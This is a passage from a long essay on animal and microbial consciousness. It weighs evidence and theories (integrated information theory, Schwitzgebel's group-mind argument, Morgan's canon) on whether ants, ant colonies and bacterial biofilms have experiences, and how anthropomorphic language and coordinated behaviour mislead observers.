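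So an ant walking on a broken leg is a little evidence against pain in ants, though the same behaviour would be stronger evidence in an animal as large as a dog. The anatomical objections also leave the question open, because they mostly establish the undisputed point that insect brains are built differently from ours.

### Should we expect to be ants?

Another argument against ant consciousness is based on population size rather than behaviour or anatomy. Ants far outnumber people. According to this argument, if ants were conscious, a randomly chosen conscious being would almost certainly be an ant, and each of us should be surprised to be human.

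Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, admits that the simple version proves too much. An Australian could reason in the same way that people in China are not conscious, since there are about 50 times as many of them. He therefore compares body weights instead of groups. From surveys of animal populations, he estimates that the number of animals of mass *m* falls off as *m*⁻³ᐟ². It follows that

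**share of animals heavier than M = √(m₀/M)**

where *m₀* is the mass of the smallest animal in the comparison. If every animal from the size of an ant upwards is conscious, only about one conscious animal in 10,000 weighs more than 10 kg. Yet you, the reader, presumably do. Standish concludes with 99% confidence that not all of these animals are conscious.

Strictly, that conclusion is about *all* animals of ant size and above, so it would also be true if ants were conscious and many other small animals were not. The bigger problem is the reference class, the group from which we imagine ourselves to be a random draw. Standish uses all conscious beings. If the right group is beings that can follow the argument, ants are excluded whether or not they are conscious, and being human is unsurprising. Standish acknowledges this alternative and says his paper could be read as being about who belongs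 in the reference class rather than about consciousness. On that reading, the argument provides no evidence about whether ants feel pain.

### How probable is it?

After reviewing emotion-like states, attention, sleep and other topics, Chittka and colleagues (2025) concluded that the evidence "builds up to an increasing probability" of some subjective experience in insects but does not make it certain. They did not give a numerical estimate of that probability. They added that the evidence would ideally all come from one species, but it currently comes from a mixture of bees, flies, crickets, wasps and ants.

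A few people have published probabilities of experience. When Rethink Priorities finished its survey of 53 features in 2019, the four team members disagreed about whether to give probabilities, so Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues each set out a personal view.

- **Daniela Waldhorn** gave categories instead of numbers. She put ants under "possibly yes", because they learn well and have complex social behaviour but there was little evidence of a pain system. Honeybees and fruit flies got "probably yes", and bacteria "very probably no".
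- **Marcus Davis** gave ants 2% to 50%, the same as honeybees, cockroaches and spiders. Chickens got 50% to 90%, and bacteria were "approximately zero".
- **Peter Hurford** raised his figure for fruit flies to 30%, from the 10% that he thought he would have given before the project. He put bacteria below 1%.
- **Jason Schukraft** declined to give any. The 53 features are not equally important, he argued, and nobody had a sound method for weighting them. He also worried that people would copy the numbers into spreadsheets and leave out the caveats.

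Davis and Hurford reached these figures by reading the evidence and reporting how confident they felt, rather than using a formula, and both warned that their numbers might be poorly calibrated. Davis largely disregarded conditioned learning after finding that even the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine was capable of it. Hurford gave weight to centralised processing, social learning, tool use and play, and found it hard to name an ability that chickens have and honeybees lack. But he suspected that the published studies were biased towards startling results.

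Davis's range is so wide that new evidence would still leave much room for disagreement. A finding in ants with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise a 2% estimate to about 7.5% and a 50% estimate to 80%. The estimates also predate the 2022 pain review and the heat-and-sugar experiment. Most of the relevant evidence since then concerns bees and flies, so it should raise the estimate for ants less than the estimates for those insects.

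## Could an ant colony or a biofilm have experiences of its own?

The coordination in nest defence and quorum sensing is a property of the group. If it were a sign of experience, the obvious candidate for having that experience would be the colony or the bacterial population, and the individual ants or bacteria might feel nothing.

A human brain is a group of cells that seems to produce experiences its individual neurons lack, so the idea that an ant colony or a biofilm could have experiences of its own is less strange than it sounds. Whether ants or bacteria ever form such a group depends on what they do with information collectively that they do not do individually.

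### How ants choose a nest

Colonies of the small ant *Temnothorax albipennis* move when something damages their nest. In *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*, Pratt, Mallon and Sumpter (2002) found that only about a third of the workers ever recruit others to a new site. A recruiter starts with "tandem runs", leading one nestmate at a time to the site. Once she finds enough nestmates there, a number called the quorum, she switches to carrying the passive majority, which is three times as fast.

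The ants detect a quorum by how often they bump into nestmates, not by counting them, as Pratt (2005) showed in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*. Ants that could not touch their nestmates in a crowded site went on leading tandem runs, as though it were empty. In a smaller site, where ants met more often, they started carrying nestmates when fewer ants were present. Much like a bacterium sensing autoinducer, an ant therefore cannot tell a large group from a tightly confined one.

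A colony can choose the best of several nest sites even when few ants have visited more than one. *Temnothorax* workers can compare sites, but *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reports that a model reproduces the colony's choices without any ant making such comparisons. Each ant in the model either accepts a site and recruits others to it, or rejects it and keeps searching.

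The quorum makes the choice of site more reliable. One or two ants may accept a poor site, but enough ants to meet the quorum seldom do so at the same time. Similarly, several workers together can tell nestmates from outsiders better than one worker can.

Colonies can also make better choices than lone ants. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) gave whole colonies and isolated ants the same choice of eight sites, half of them good and half poor. Science News reports that lone ants chose a good site only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Colonies did better because each ant visited just one or two sites and avoided being overloaded.

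The group gains this advantage by dividing the work among its members. Ten people can read a pile of job applications more carefully than one person can, but we don't conclude from this that the group has experiences of its own.

Other differences between colonies and ants are harder to explain by the sharing of work. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises several. A lone ant takes longer to move when two nests are similar than when they differ, whereas a colony takes less time. Adding a decoy, an option that ought to be irrelevant, can sway an ant but not a colony. Colonies also do better than individuals at hard discriminations and worse at easy ones. So a colony has something like a psychology of its own, with strengths and weaknesses that differ from its members'. These differences show that some of the processing happens between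 the ants, but not that the colony experiences anything.

### A colony's heat threshold

Clonal raider ants, which panic at alarm pheromone, also leave the nest when the ground gets too warm. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) used this response to measure the temperature threshold at which a whole colony leaves. They put ants on a 10-centimetre square of plaster at 26 °C. Every two hours they raised the temperature for 15 minutes and checked whether at least 90% of the ants were outside the nest together for 30 seconds.

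Ten colonies of 36 workers evacuated about half the time at about 34.1 °C, their threshold temperature. In tests of colonies of 10 to 200 ants, larger colonies had higher thresholds.

This result is surprising. If the ants were pooling noisy temperature readings, a larger colony should be more consistent but have the same threshold. If they were acting as lookouts, a larger colony should have a lower threshold, because it is more likely to include an ant that notices weak heat. Gal and Kronauer conclude that the colony combines information about the outside temperature with information about its own size.

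The timing suggests how this happened. In the first one to three minutes, some ants became active, apparently each according to its own sensitivity. Over the next several minutes, the ants influenced one another, and at intermediate temperatures the colony ended up either almost entirely out or almost entirely settled. Some active ants calmed down again, and some that had stayed put left.

Gal and Kronauer modelled this as a contest between active ants, which excite the others, and settled ants, which calm them. The colony evacuates if the fraction of ants that respond at first is greater than

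**m = NJᵣ/(Jₚ + NJᵣ)**

where *N* is the number of ants, *Jₚ* is the strength of the exciting influence and *Jᵣ* is the strength of the calming one. Only the calming influence grows with *N*. One reason might be that active ants excite others by touch, and an ant in a packed nest already touches as many neighbours as it can, whereas a calming pheromone would build up as more ants released it.

If *Jₚ* is 100 times *Jᵣ*, for example, a colony of 10 evacuates when 9% of its ants initially respond, while a colony of 200 evacuates only when 67% do. Making 67% of the ants respond takes more heat than making 9% respond, so larger colonies have a higher threshold.

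In this model, nothing in the colony has to represent its size. Size affects the outcome because one influence adds up and the other does not. Similarly, a large pan of water boils later than a small one, though nothing in the pan represents its size. The colony is more complicated, but the comparison shows why being sensitive to one's own state is far from being aware of it.

### Electrical waves in biofilms

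Bacterial biofilms look even more like a brain. Prindle, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Ion channels enable electrical communication within bacterial communities*, found electrical signals travelling through biofilms of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. The signals depend on potassium channels, pores that let potassium ions through the cell membrane. Neurons have potassium channels too, and biologists learned much of how such channels work by studying bacterial ones.

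The signal solves a problem of supply. Cells at the edge of a biofilm take up the nutrient glutamate before it can reach the cells inside. Prindle and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. Cells in the interior run short of glutamate, which opens a potassium channel named YugO. Potassium flows out, because its concentration inside a cell is nearly 40 times that outside.
2. The extra potassium reduces the voltage across the membranes of neighbouring cells. They need that voltage to take up glutamate, so they run short as well.
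3. The neighbours open their own channels and pass the signal on.
4. When the wave reaches the edge, the cells there take up less glutamate, which leaves more for the interior.

Several experiments support this. A dye that tracks voltage showed that the voltage rose and fell in step even in distant parts of a biofilm. The potassium signal did not weaken with distance, as it would have if potassium were only diffusing. Flooding the biofilm with potassium, so that none could flow out, stopped the oscillations. Cells without the gene for YugO released no potassium when starved of glutamate. When the researchers removed only the part of YugO that controls its opening, the wave faded on its way to the edge.

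Potassium signalling occurs in more than one species. *Emergence of ion-channel-mediated electrical oscillations in Escherichia coli biofilms* reports it in *E. coli*, and *Physical communication pathways in bacteria* describes waves from a *B. subtilis* biofilm reaching cells of another species outside it.

Prindle and colleagues note that glutamate is also the most common excitatory signal between neurons, and find it "intriguing" to think that bacterial and human channels might have similar functions in long-range communication. They do not suggest that a biofilm feels anything. The similarity is real, but ion channels also carry the wave that makes the heart beat, and few people think the heart has experiences. The brain seems special because of what its signals do. A potassium wave conveys roughly one thing, that cells are short of food, and each cell reacts in much the same way. Prindle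 and colleagues reproduced the wave in a model with a single type of channel and a leak. The wave is closer to an elaborate version of the flashing plastic beads than to a simple brain.

### The Ant Colony Test

In *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, Friedman and Søvik (2019), two biologists who study social insects, use colonies to examine theories of consciousness, rather than using a theory to decide whether colonies are conscious. They compare this to checking a kitchen scale. A cook normally trusts the scale to weigh flour, but if it gives a different reading each time, the cook puts a known weight on it to find out what is wrong with the scale.

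The "Ant Colony Test" can show what a theory of consciousness implies about colonies and whether its supporters are willing to accept that implication. It cannot show that the theory is false, because nobody knows whether a colony has experiences.

**Anatomical theories** tie consciousness to particular brain structures. A colony is not a brain, so these theories rule out colony consciousness. Friedman and Søvik think they also have little to offer about computers or any other system built differently from us. This limits the theories but does not make them wrong, since a theory of human digestion is limited in the same way.

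**Functional theories** tie consciousness to patterns of activity, such as rhythms in the brain. Ant colonies also have rhythms, on scales from seconds to seasons, which arise from interactions among ants much as brain rhythms arise from interactions among neurons. Friedman and Søvik argue that anyone who takes brain rhythms as a sign of consciousness must either do the same for colonies or explain the difference. One possible explanation is that rhythms may indicate whether a human is conscious only because the rest of a human brain is already in place, just as a running engine indicates that a car can move when the engine is in the car, but not when it is on a workbench. Anyone who gives this explanation, however, is no longer claiming that the rhythm alone is enough.

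Klein and Barron's spatial theory attributes experience to insects because their brains model the animal's position in space. A colony uses the food around its nest efficiently, although no ant needs to know the whole area. Friedman and Søvik tentatively conclude from this that the colony has a spatial sense. The theory also requires the information to come together in one central place, which a colony seems to lack. But Friedman and Søvik doubt that anyone has said clearly what "central" means or why it matters, since no single neuron has all the information either.

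They add that colonies fall for spatial illusions. Prospect's *What it's like to be an ant* (2021) describes the best-known example, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When experimenters laid out pieces of melon in the same arrangement, ants walked in file along the edges of the missing triangle. I doubt this is much like a human illusion. Those edges are also the straight lines between pieces of food, so I would expect ants walking between them to lay trails there.

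Cognitive-bias tests, which use ambiguous signals, suggest pessimism in stressed bees. Friedman and Søvik knew of no such test on a colony, but they propose one. Experimenters would train a colony to forage more after one signal and less after another, then shake the nest or give the ants a drug that affects dopamine, and present a signal halfway between the two. If the colony foraged less than an undisturbed one, it would have met the same standard as the bees. Friedman and Søvik ask why anyone should accept the result for a bee but not for a colony.

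A colony might seem pessimistic only because each of its ants is. If shaking makes every worker warier, the colony will forage less even if it is nothing more than its workers. Friedman and Søvik anticipate a similar objection and reply that a drug also acts on a person through individual neurons. But an ant, unlike a neuron, can probably be tested for pessimism, so experimenters could test the workers alone as well as together. If the colony showed a bias that none of its members did, there would be a much better reason to attribute the bias to the colony, although this would not settle whether the colony felt bad.

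Friedman and Søvik also consider the free-energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Under this framework, a system becomes more sentient as it predicts further ahead, and colonies prepare for seasons that are months away. But under the same framework, a self-aware system must also consider alternatives that have not happened, and Friston has said it is unclear whether colonies do.

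Friedman and Søvik "remain agnostic" about whether colonies are conscious. They think researchers must either accept that colonies are conscious or admit that current approaches are inadequate. It seems more likely to me that the approaches are inadequate, because most of them rest on evidence from humans, which Birch found to be a weak basis for conclusions about insects.

### Can a colony and its ants both be conscious?

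Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a more definite answer. Its proponents start from features they consider self-evident in any experience, such as its unity, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. The central quantity, Φ (phi), roughly measures how much the causal powers of a whole system exceed those of its parts. To find it, one imagines cutting the system in two where the cut would make the least difference, and measures that difference. If there is none, Φ is zero and, according to IIT, the system as a whole has no experience.

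Under a second rule, exclusion, only the system with the highest Φ among overlapping systems is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, illustrate this with two people talking. The pair has a Φ above zero because each person affects the other, but the connections within each brain are far richer than the conversation between them. By this rule, each person therefore has an experience and the pair does not. They also analysed a small network in which five clusters each had a Φ of 0.19 and the whole network had only 0.03. Under the theory, each cluster has experience and the network as a whole has none.

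The same reasoning applies to ants. The neurons in an ant's brain are densely connected, while ants influence one another through touch and a few chemicals, so if the ants are conscious, the colony almost certainly is not.

Friedman and Søvik suggest, by contrast, that IIT may favour a conscious colony, because an integrated colony has a higher Φ than the same workers kept apart. That is probably true of the colony, but two people also have a higher Φ when talking than when in separate rooms. For the colony to be conscious under IIT, its Φ would have to exceed that of a single ant, not just that of the separated workers. As Friedman and Søvik acknowledge, nobody has calculated Φ for any real organism, so both sides are estimating.

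IIT gives a less definite answer about biofilms, because a bacterium is much simpler inside than an ant. Under the theory, even a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory has a trace of experience, so a cell might have some too. But Tononi and Koch report that Φ is low in simulated networks whose connections are weak or uniform. A biofilm in which every cell responds to potassium in the same way looks like such a network.

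Exclusion has the odd consequence that whether an ant can suffer would depend on what it is part of. If each ant in a colony has a Φ of 10 and the colony has a Φ of 9, the ants are conscious and the colony is not. If the ants then begin to communicate a little more and the colony's Φ rises to 11, the colony becomes conscious and every ant that forms part of it stops having experiences of its own, even an ant whose brain has not changed and that still flinches from heat.

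Tononi and Koch accept this. They say that if a future device linked two brains closely enough, an "über-mind" would replace the two people's minds. They also say that, according to the theory, one mind would suddenly become two if the roughly 200 million nerve fibres connecting the halves of the brain gradually weakened.

The brain makes this consequence easier to accept. Half a brain may well be able to support a mind alone, yet people with intact brains do not seem to have an extra mind in each half. So whether a piece of tissue has a mind of its own could depend on what it is connected to. But it is hard to believe that a slight change in how *other* ants communicate could end one ant's pain. That would also seem to conflict with the theory's starting point that an experience exists from its own perspective, independently of anything outside it. A defender can reply that once the colony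 passes the threshold, the ant is no longer a separate thing with a perspective.

I think the objection is a good reason to doubt exclusion, but not a reason to believe that colonies are conscious. Without exclusion, IIT would allow an ant and its colony to be conscious at the same time. It would also have to allow every pair of people in conversation to have an experience of its own, which is the result exclusion was meant to avoid.

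### Antheads, Aunt Hillary and the United States

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that many people are too quick to dismiss group minds. His target is materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A materialist should accept that rabbits are conscious, because they are physically so much like us.
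2. A materialist should also accept that aliens would be conscious if they behaved much as we do, even if they were made very differently. Denying it would be prejudice in favour of life on Earth.
3. Some possible aliens of this kind would have parts scattered through space.
4. So being made of separate parts does not prevent a thing from being conscious, and a group that does the right things should count too.

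One of his imaginary species is the "Antarean antheads", large animals that act much like people but have millions of insects in their heads instead of neurons. In *Philosophy Phriday Antarean Antheads* (2017), the insects leave one body for another. Afterwards the antheads remember what they were thinking on the way and talk about how airy it felt to have no body.

Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States already does the kinds of things that materialists associate with consciousness. It monitors itself, processes information in complex ways, pursues goals and even describes and criticises itself in language. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), he left open whether to accept that the country is conscious, reject materialism, look for a reason to block the argument or become sceptical about this way of doing philosophy.

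François Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, defends a principle on which a group cannot be conscious if it has conscious members that are related to the whole in a certain way. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle may not exclude every real group, seems ad hoc, and makes a group's experience depend on the internal details of its members. The last objection resembles the objection that IIT makes an ant's experience depend on the colony around it.

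Even if Schwitzgebel is right, his argument only removes one objection to conscious ant colonies, that they consist of separate animals. It does not provide evidence that they are conscious. His imagined antheads count as conscious because they behave like people, but real colonies do not talk, remember journeys or describe themselves. A biofilm is even further from meeting his criteria.

The most famous conscious ant colony is Aunt Hillary, a fictional character Douglas Hofstadter invented for a dialogue in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which he and Daniel Dennett reprinted in *The Mind's I*. Her friend the Anteater converses with her by drawing trails in the ground and reading how her ants rearrange themselves. The ants don't understand the conversation, because its meaning lies in large patterns of activity that pass through teams of ants, as thoughts might pass through teams of neurons.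 The same ants had previously formed a colony with a different personality, but a storm scattered them and they regrouped as Aunt Hillary.

The story clearly illustrates how a mind could depend on organisation rather than on particular parts. But Aunt Hillary seems conscious because Hofstadter gave her the ability to converse. Real ant networks also differ from neural ones. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* points out that contacts between animals in a swarm are temporary, anonymous and noisy, while connections between neurons are stable and adjustable. A fixed network can store a lifetime of learning in the strength of its connections, and it is hard to see how ants that keep changing partners could do the same. However, each ant can do far more than a neuron.

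The philosopher Christian List accepts that organisations such as companies and courts can be agents, with beliefs and goals that are not simply those of their members. But he argues, tentatively and with the help of IIT, that they lack phenomenal experience because their information is not integrated in the right way. This separates agency from experience, which the term "hive mind" conflates. A *Temnothorax* colony might literally choose a nest, with the choice belonging to the colony rather than to any ant, and still have no experience of its own. List's argument against group experience depends on IIT, but we can distinguish agency from experience without accepting that theory.

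### Does coordination itself matter?

IIT relies on integration, and Schwitzgebel's argument relies on self-monitoring, goals and complex processing. None of these arguments relies on coordination as such. Cases where coordination occurs without these other features, or they occur without it, can help show whether coordination adds anything.

Coordination alone does not make a group mind plausible, and too much uniformity seems to count against experience. A hundred identical thermostats in a hundred houses will all switch on during the same cold night, but none affects another, so there is no integration. In a generalised epileptic seizure, huge numbers of neurons fire intensely and in step, and the person loses consciousness. Tononi and Koch's explanation is that the activity has become stereotyped, so the brain has fewer distinct states available. In an alert brain, different regions do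 different things while influencing one another.

Coordination can still be a clue to integration, because parts that affect one another often act together. Gal and Kronauer gave three colonies the same 33 °C pulse 24 times, and on some occasions most of the ants left while on others most stayed. Since the heat was the same every time, it could not explain why the ants' decisions varied together. The average correlation between two ants was 0.42, which is good evidence that they were influencing one another. Once that is established, what matters is how rich the influence is, and the coordination is not evidence of that.

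By that measure, nest defence and quorum sensing are weak candidates for a group mind. In a mass attack, many ants do nearly the same thing in response to the same chemical. In quorum sensing, each cell responds to one shared concentration, which carries most of the information the cells get about one another. Choosing a nest is a better candidate, because ants with different information do different jobs and the outcome depends on how their findings combine.

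## Why do people see feelings in coordinated behaviour, and how can the mistake be avoided?

Coordination is weak evidence of experience in cells, ants and colonies, but it looks stronger than it is. Someone who watches hundreds of ants swarm over an intruder will probably see anger, and learning about alarm pheromone does not remove that impression. Psychologists have studied such impressions using objects that hardly anyone thinks have feelings.

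### Two triangles and a disc

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film about two and a half minutes long by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens like a door.

Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The others described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds.

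A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people. All but one called the large triangle aggressive or something similar, and 33 said that the disc went into the rectangle because it was frightened or wanted shelter. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman. The viewers largely agreed about which feelings to attribute, but because they had been told to see people, their answers don't show how readily they would have attributed feelings unprompted.

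A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, a man resigned himself to Fate, and in another, a prisoner escaped his executioner.

Heider and Simmel traced these interpretations to simple features of the motion. When one shape touched another and the second immediately moved off in the same direction, viewers saw a blow. When the film was reversed, the shape that had been hit appeared to do the hitting. When shapes moved in single file, viewers saw chasing or leading depending on the rest of the story, much as a dog running behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one seems to be following it. The three shapes seemed to be agents because they moved by themselves. The door never did, so viewers always saw a shape as moving the door.

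Moving together mattered too. Everyone in the second group saw the small triangle and the disc as allies, mainly because the two arrived together, often moved together and left together. A mass attack by ants has all these features, since the ants move by themselves, react to the intruder before touching it and seem to be on the same side.

This limits how much the impression itself can count as evidence. Suppose unfeeling things that move like this give people an impression of feeling 33 times out of 34. Even if creatures with feelings always gave that impression, the likelihood ratio would be only 34/33, or about 1.03. The rate of 33 out of 34 would be too high for unfeeling things in general, because the film includes a staged fight, but a mass attack also looks like a fight.

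The viewers probably didn't believe that the cardboard shapes were angry. One called the large triangle "the villain" and joked about not having caught the exact conversation. Heider and Simmel also used some "anthropomorphic" words, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. Describing motion in terms of feelings is often just convenient. With ants, though, the description might also be true, and we can't tell from the impression alone whether it is.

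Another cue is whether the viewer controls the display. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) cites an experiment in which displays that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when people could start them at will.

People also attribute feelings to animals because they behave like humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who are asked why they think their pets are conscious often point to similarities with human behaviour. Relying on this resemblance can also lead people to overlook minds. Branding's *Can a marker approach exclude?* quotes the philosopher Kristin Andrews's warning that we may fail to recognise meaningful patterns in animals whose bodies move very differently from ours, such as spiders and bees. Ants biting at a nylon tether to free a nestmate look much less striking than a mass attack, but their behaviour is better evidence of experience.

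### Words that suggest minds

Biologists' vocabulary can strengthen these impressions. In a human meeting, a quorum is the number of members who must be present for a decision to count. Bassler goes further in *Quorum Sensing*, an introduction for students, describing bacteria that "talk", take a census, tell friend from foe, cheat and eavesdrop.

Bassler also explains the mechanism plainly and says that the bacteria's "words" are chemicals. But she writes that bacteria "know" many other cells are around, although she told Sean Carroll that they have no clue how many there are. These statements are compatible if "know" only means that the cells respond to a molecule that usually accumulates in a crowd. A reader who takes the word literally will think that bacteria are aware of the other cells.

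The early researchers used more neutral terms. In 1965 Alexander Tomasz, who studied how bacteria take up DNA, called the signal he had found a "hormone-like activator", and Kenneth Nealson called the signal in *V. fischeri* an "autoinducer".

Many terms in the study of bacteria and ants have both a technical meaning and an everyday one:

| Term | Technical meaning | What the everyday word adds |
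|---|---|---|
| Talking | Releasing a molecule that changes what other cells do | Wanting to be understood |
| Voting | Contributing to a signal that triggers a group response | Preferring one outcome |
| Cheating | Benefiting from a shared product without helping to make it | Knowingly breaking a rule |
| Altruism | Reducing one's own reproduction while increasing another's | Caring about the other |
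| Soldier | A large worker, often with a big head and jaws | Duty and orders |
| Queen | A female that lays eggs | Authority over the colony |

People can read the everyday meaning of "cheating" into its technical use. Suppose bacteria secrete an enzyme that digests food outside their cells, but make it only when they detect enough autoinducer. A mutation breaks the autoinducer receptor in one cell. Its descendants make little enzyme but still absorb the food that their neighbours' enzyme releases, so they have more energy for growth. Biologists call this cheating, and a news report might say that selfish bacteria were exploiting their hard-working neighbours.

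A neutral version would be "Cells that could not detect the autoinducer made less enzyme and multiplied faster in a mixed culture." This keeps everything the researchers measured and leaves out the motive. The cheating metaphor also fits badly, because a human cheat has to know what the others are doing, while these cells have lost the ability to detect the signal.

Banning such words would be a mistake, because thinking about cheats helps biologists predict when cooperation will collapse. Bassler believes the old dogma that bacteria were too primitive for social behaviour probably held the field back, and says scientists dismissed the early discoveries for years as quirks of a few obscure species. The words cause trouble when someone uses them as evidence for feelings, so it is best to translate them into literal terms before drawing that conclusion.

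Reber and colleagues make this kind of inference about plants when they ask why a species that feels no pain would be sensitive to compounds that block pain. But anaesthetics are named for their effect on people, and they may affect plants without removing a feeling.

Emotional language doesn't always show what a writer believes. Chittka and colleagues report that the early bee researcher Hugo von Buttel-Reepen described swarming bees as if they were "drunk with joy", but concluded that bees have either no consciousness or only the lowest degree of it.

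### An interview with bacteria

Reber's *A bull-session with bacteria* openly gives bacteria human voices, imagining an interview with two of them through a Universal Translator borrowed from a *Star Trek* museum. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* asks how it could absorb good molecules and avoid toxic ones if it didn't have a good feeling on meeting lactose and pain on meeting strong salt solution. But in *E. coli*, receptors, enzymes and motors are enough to explain how the cell swims towards food and away from harm.

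The other bacterium, *Lactobacillus salivarius*, explains how colonies share food. When the bacteria in the middle go hungry, they send a signal "asking our friends out there to slow down". It says the friends always do, because "we're a very altruistic bunch".

This closely resembles the potassium waves that Prindle and colleagues found in biofilms. Potassium from the starving cells makes it harder for the outer cells to take up food, so they eat less. An equally imaginative writer could have called this sabotage. As with the film that Heider and Simmel ran backwards, the same events support opposite stories about motives, which is a good sign that the storyteller supplied the motives.

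Reber believes that bacteria have feelings, but his interview with them is plainly fictional. Its translator turns their chemical signals into complaints and requests, which already assumes that they have feelings, so the interview illustrates his theory without supporting it.

### Morgan's canon

The best-known safeguard against such stories is Morgan's canon. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes Conwy Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule that we may not explain an action by a "higher psychical faculty" if we can explain it by one lower "in the psychological scale". Under the canon, if an ant attacks because pheromone has pushed it past a threshold, we may not add that it wants revenge.

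Since the 1890s, people have often misread Morgan's canon as a rule that the simplest explanation is best. This misreading makes the canon harder to defend because, as the philosopher Elliott Sober objected, simplicity alone is no reason to think an explanation is true. We need a reason, probably an evolutionary one, to expect animals to have the simpler mechanism.

For quorum sensing, there is reason to favour the simpler explanation, because the mechanism needs few parts and could have evolved from cells leaking waste. For ants, it isn't clear which explanation is simpler. Suppose that an alarmed insect fights harder, learns less about food and responds differently to injury. Three separate, simple rules could explain this, but so could one internal state that affects all three behaviours. The single state might be the "higher" faculty, yet it could be easier to evolve than three unconnected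 rules.

This is not reason enough to abandon the canon. *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025) defends Morgan's original argument, which philosophers had generally considered fatally flawed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another way to read the canon, as protection against the known bias of seeing feelings too easily. On this reading, researchers should have to show that basic mechanisms can't explain a behaviour before they attribute anything more humanlike.

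A rule that demands extra evidence before attributing feelings will lead people to miss more feelings that exist, though it is reasonable if over-attribution is the only bias. *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026) reports Sober's view that both kinds of error are bad and that scientists can reduce them by having no default assumption.

Researchers can instead test the explanations against each other. The experiment on ants' "grudges" is a good model, because it included ants that had fought a different colony, which ruled out general irritability as the whole explanation.

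Dawkins (2022), in *Unconscious humans, autonomous machines and the difficulty of knowing which animals are sentient*, argues that simple machines could easily meet all eight of the pain criteria that Birch and colleagues helped to develop. If so, an animal might pass every test without feeling anything. Controlled experiments are still the best of these safeguards because they can show that an explanation is wrong, whereas the canon is only a guide to which explanation to prefer in the meantime.

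### The opposite mistake

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite mistake "anthropodenial", meaning a refusal to accept humanlike traits in animals that may have them. He argued that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the causes are probably alike too, because otherwise the same behaviour would have had to evolve twice.

This argument is strong for chimpanzees but much weaker for ants, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and may have had a very simple nervous system. It gives hardly any support to claims that bacteria have feelings. Ants may still feel something, but our kinship with them is not enough to show it.

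The philosopher Cameron Buckner identified a different problem: sceptics often compare animals with an inflated picture of humans. For instance, they might say that an ant can't be afraid because it doesn't know why it is running and is only reacting to the ants around it. But people caught in a stampede may not know what started it either, and they are still frightened. A fair comparison uses what people actually do, including when they act from habit or copy others.

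Chittka and colleagues complain of a double standard in scientific vocabulary. When a rat learns that a signal predicts an electric shock, researchers call this "fear conditioning". When a fly or a bee learns much the same thing and shows some similar changes in behaviour and even heart rate, they call it "just" classical conditioning.

The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle which word to use. One could start saying that flies learn fear, or stop saying that this experiment shows fear in rats. Joseph LeDoux's distinction between defensive circuits and conscious fear is a reason for the second option. There may also be independent evidence that rats feel fear, in which case using different words for rats and flies could be right even though this experiment doesn't justify it.

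### Should research start by assuming experience?

Kristin Andrews proposes reversing the usual starting point and studying animals on the assumption that they are conscious. In *What is it like to be a crab?*, she blames the slow progress of consciousness science partly on a 1990 paper by Francis Crick and Christof Koch. They thought it was not useful to argue about whether octopuses, fruit flies or roundworms were conscious, and concentrated on vision in mammals. Andrews compares this to taking apart an electronic calculator to learn how machines add, when one could start with an abacus.

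Her abacus might be the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is already a standard laboratory animal and can learn to avoid salt after encountering it with garlic. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 24% accepted or leaned towards the view that worms are conscious, compared with 35% for flies and 89% for cats.

Existing tests don't settle whether the worm *C. elegans* is sentient. Irvine (2022) notes that it meets three of the eight pain criteria, which would count as "substantial evidence" of sentience, but concludes that it probably isn't sentient because it fails many others. Andrews (2022), in *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*, considers how a broader set of markers could raise confidence that even *C. elegans* and sponges are sentient.

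Andrews treats the assumption as a way to improve research, not as a conclusion. In a post on the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, she says that further study might show that some species are not conscious.

Branding explains that Andrews starts from features that make people recognise minds in one another, then looks for other features that go with them. Organisms that lack these markers might be conscious in some other way, just as a detector can miss metal in the ground, so a missing marker can't rule consciousness out. If every animal is assumed to be conscious until there is evidence against it, and missing markers are not such evidence, then almost nothing researchers might find could count against the assumption.

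Andrews replies that studying many animals will eventually produce a well-supported theory of consciousness, which can then show that some of them aren't conscious. That could work, but assuming from the start that the animals are conscious might also distort the theory. If researchers count worms as conscious when they aren't, they will reject a correct theory if it requires something worms lack.

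### Would the proposal extend to bacteria?

Andrews limits her proposal to animals for now, though she suggests that studying consciousness in plants and fungi may later be useful. *Everything and nothing is conscious* considers going further. It distinguishes an "actual hypothesis", which reflects the evidence, from a "working hypothesis", which scientists adopt because it leads to productive research. Under this distinction, someone could study bacteria as if they were conscious while thinking that they probably aren't.

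The distinction is sensible, but it may not hold outside the laboratory. The same paper warns that even a clearly labelled working hypothesis can make people more credulous about what is true.

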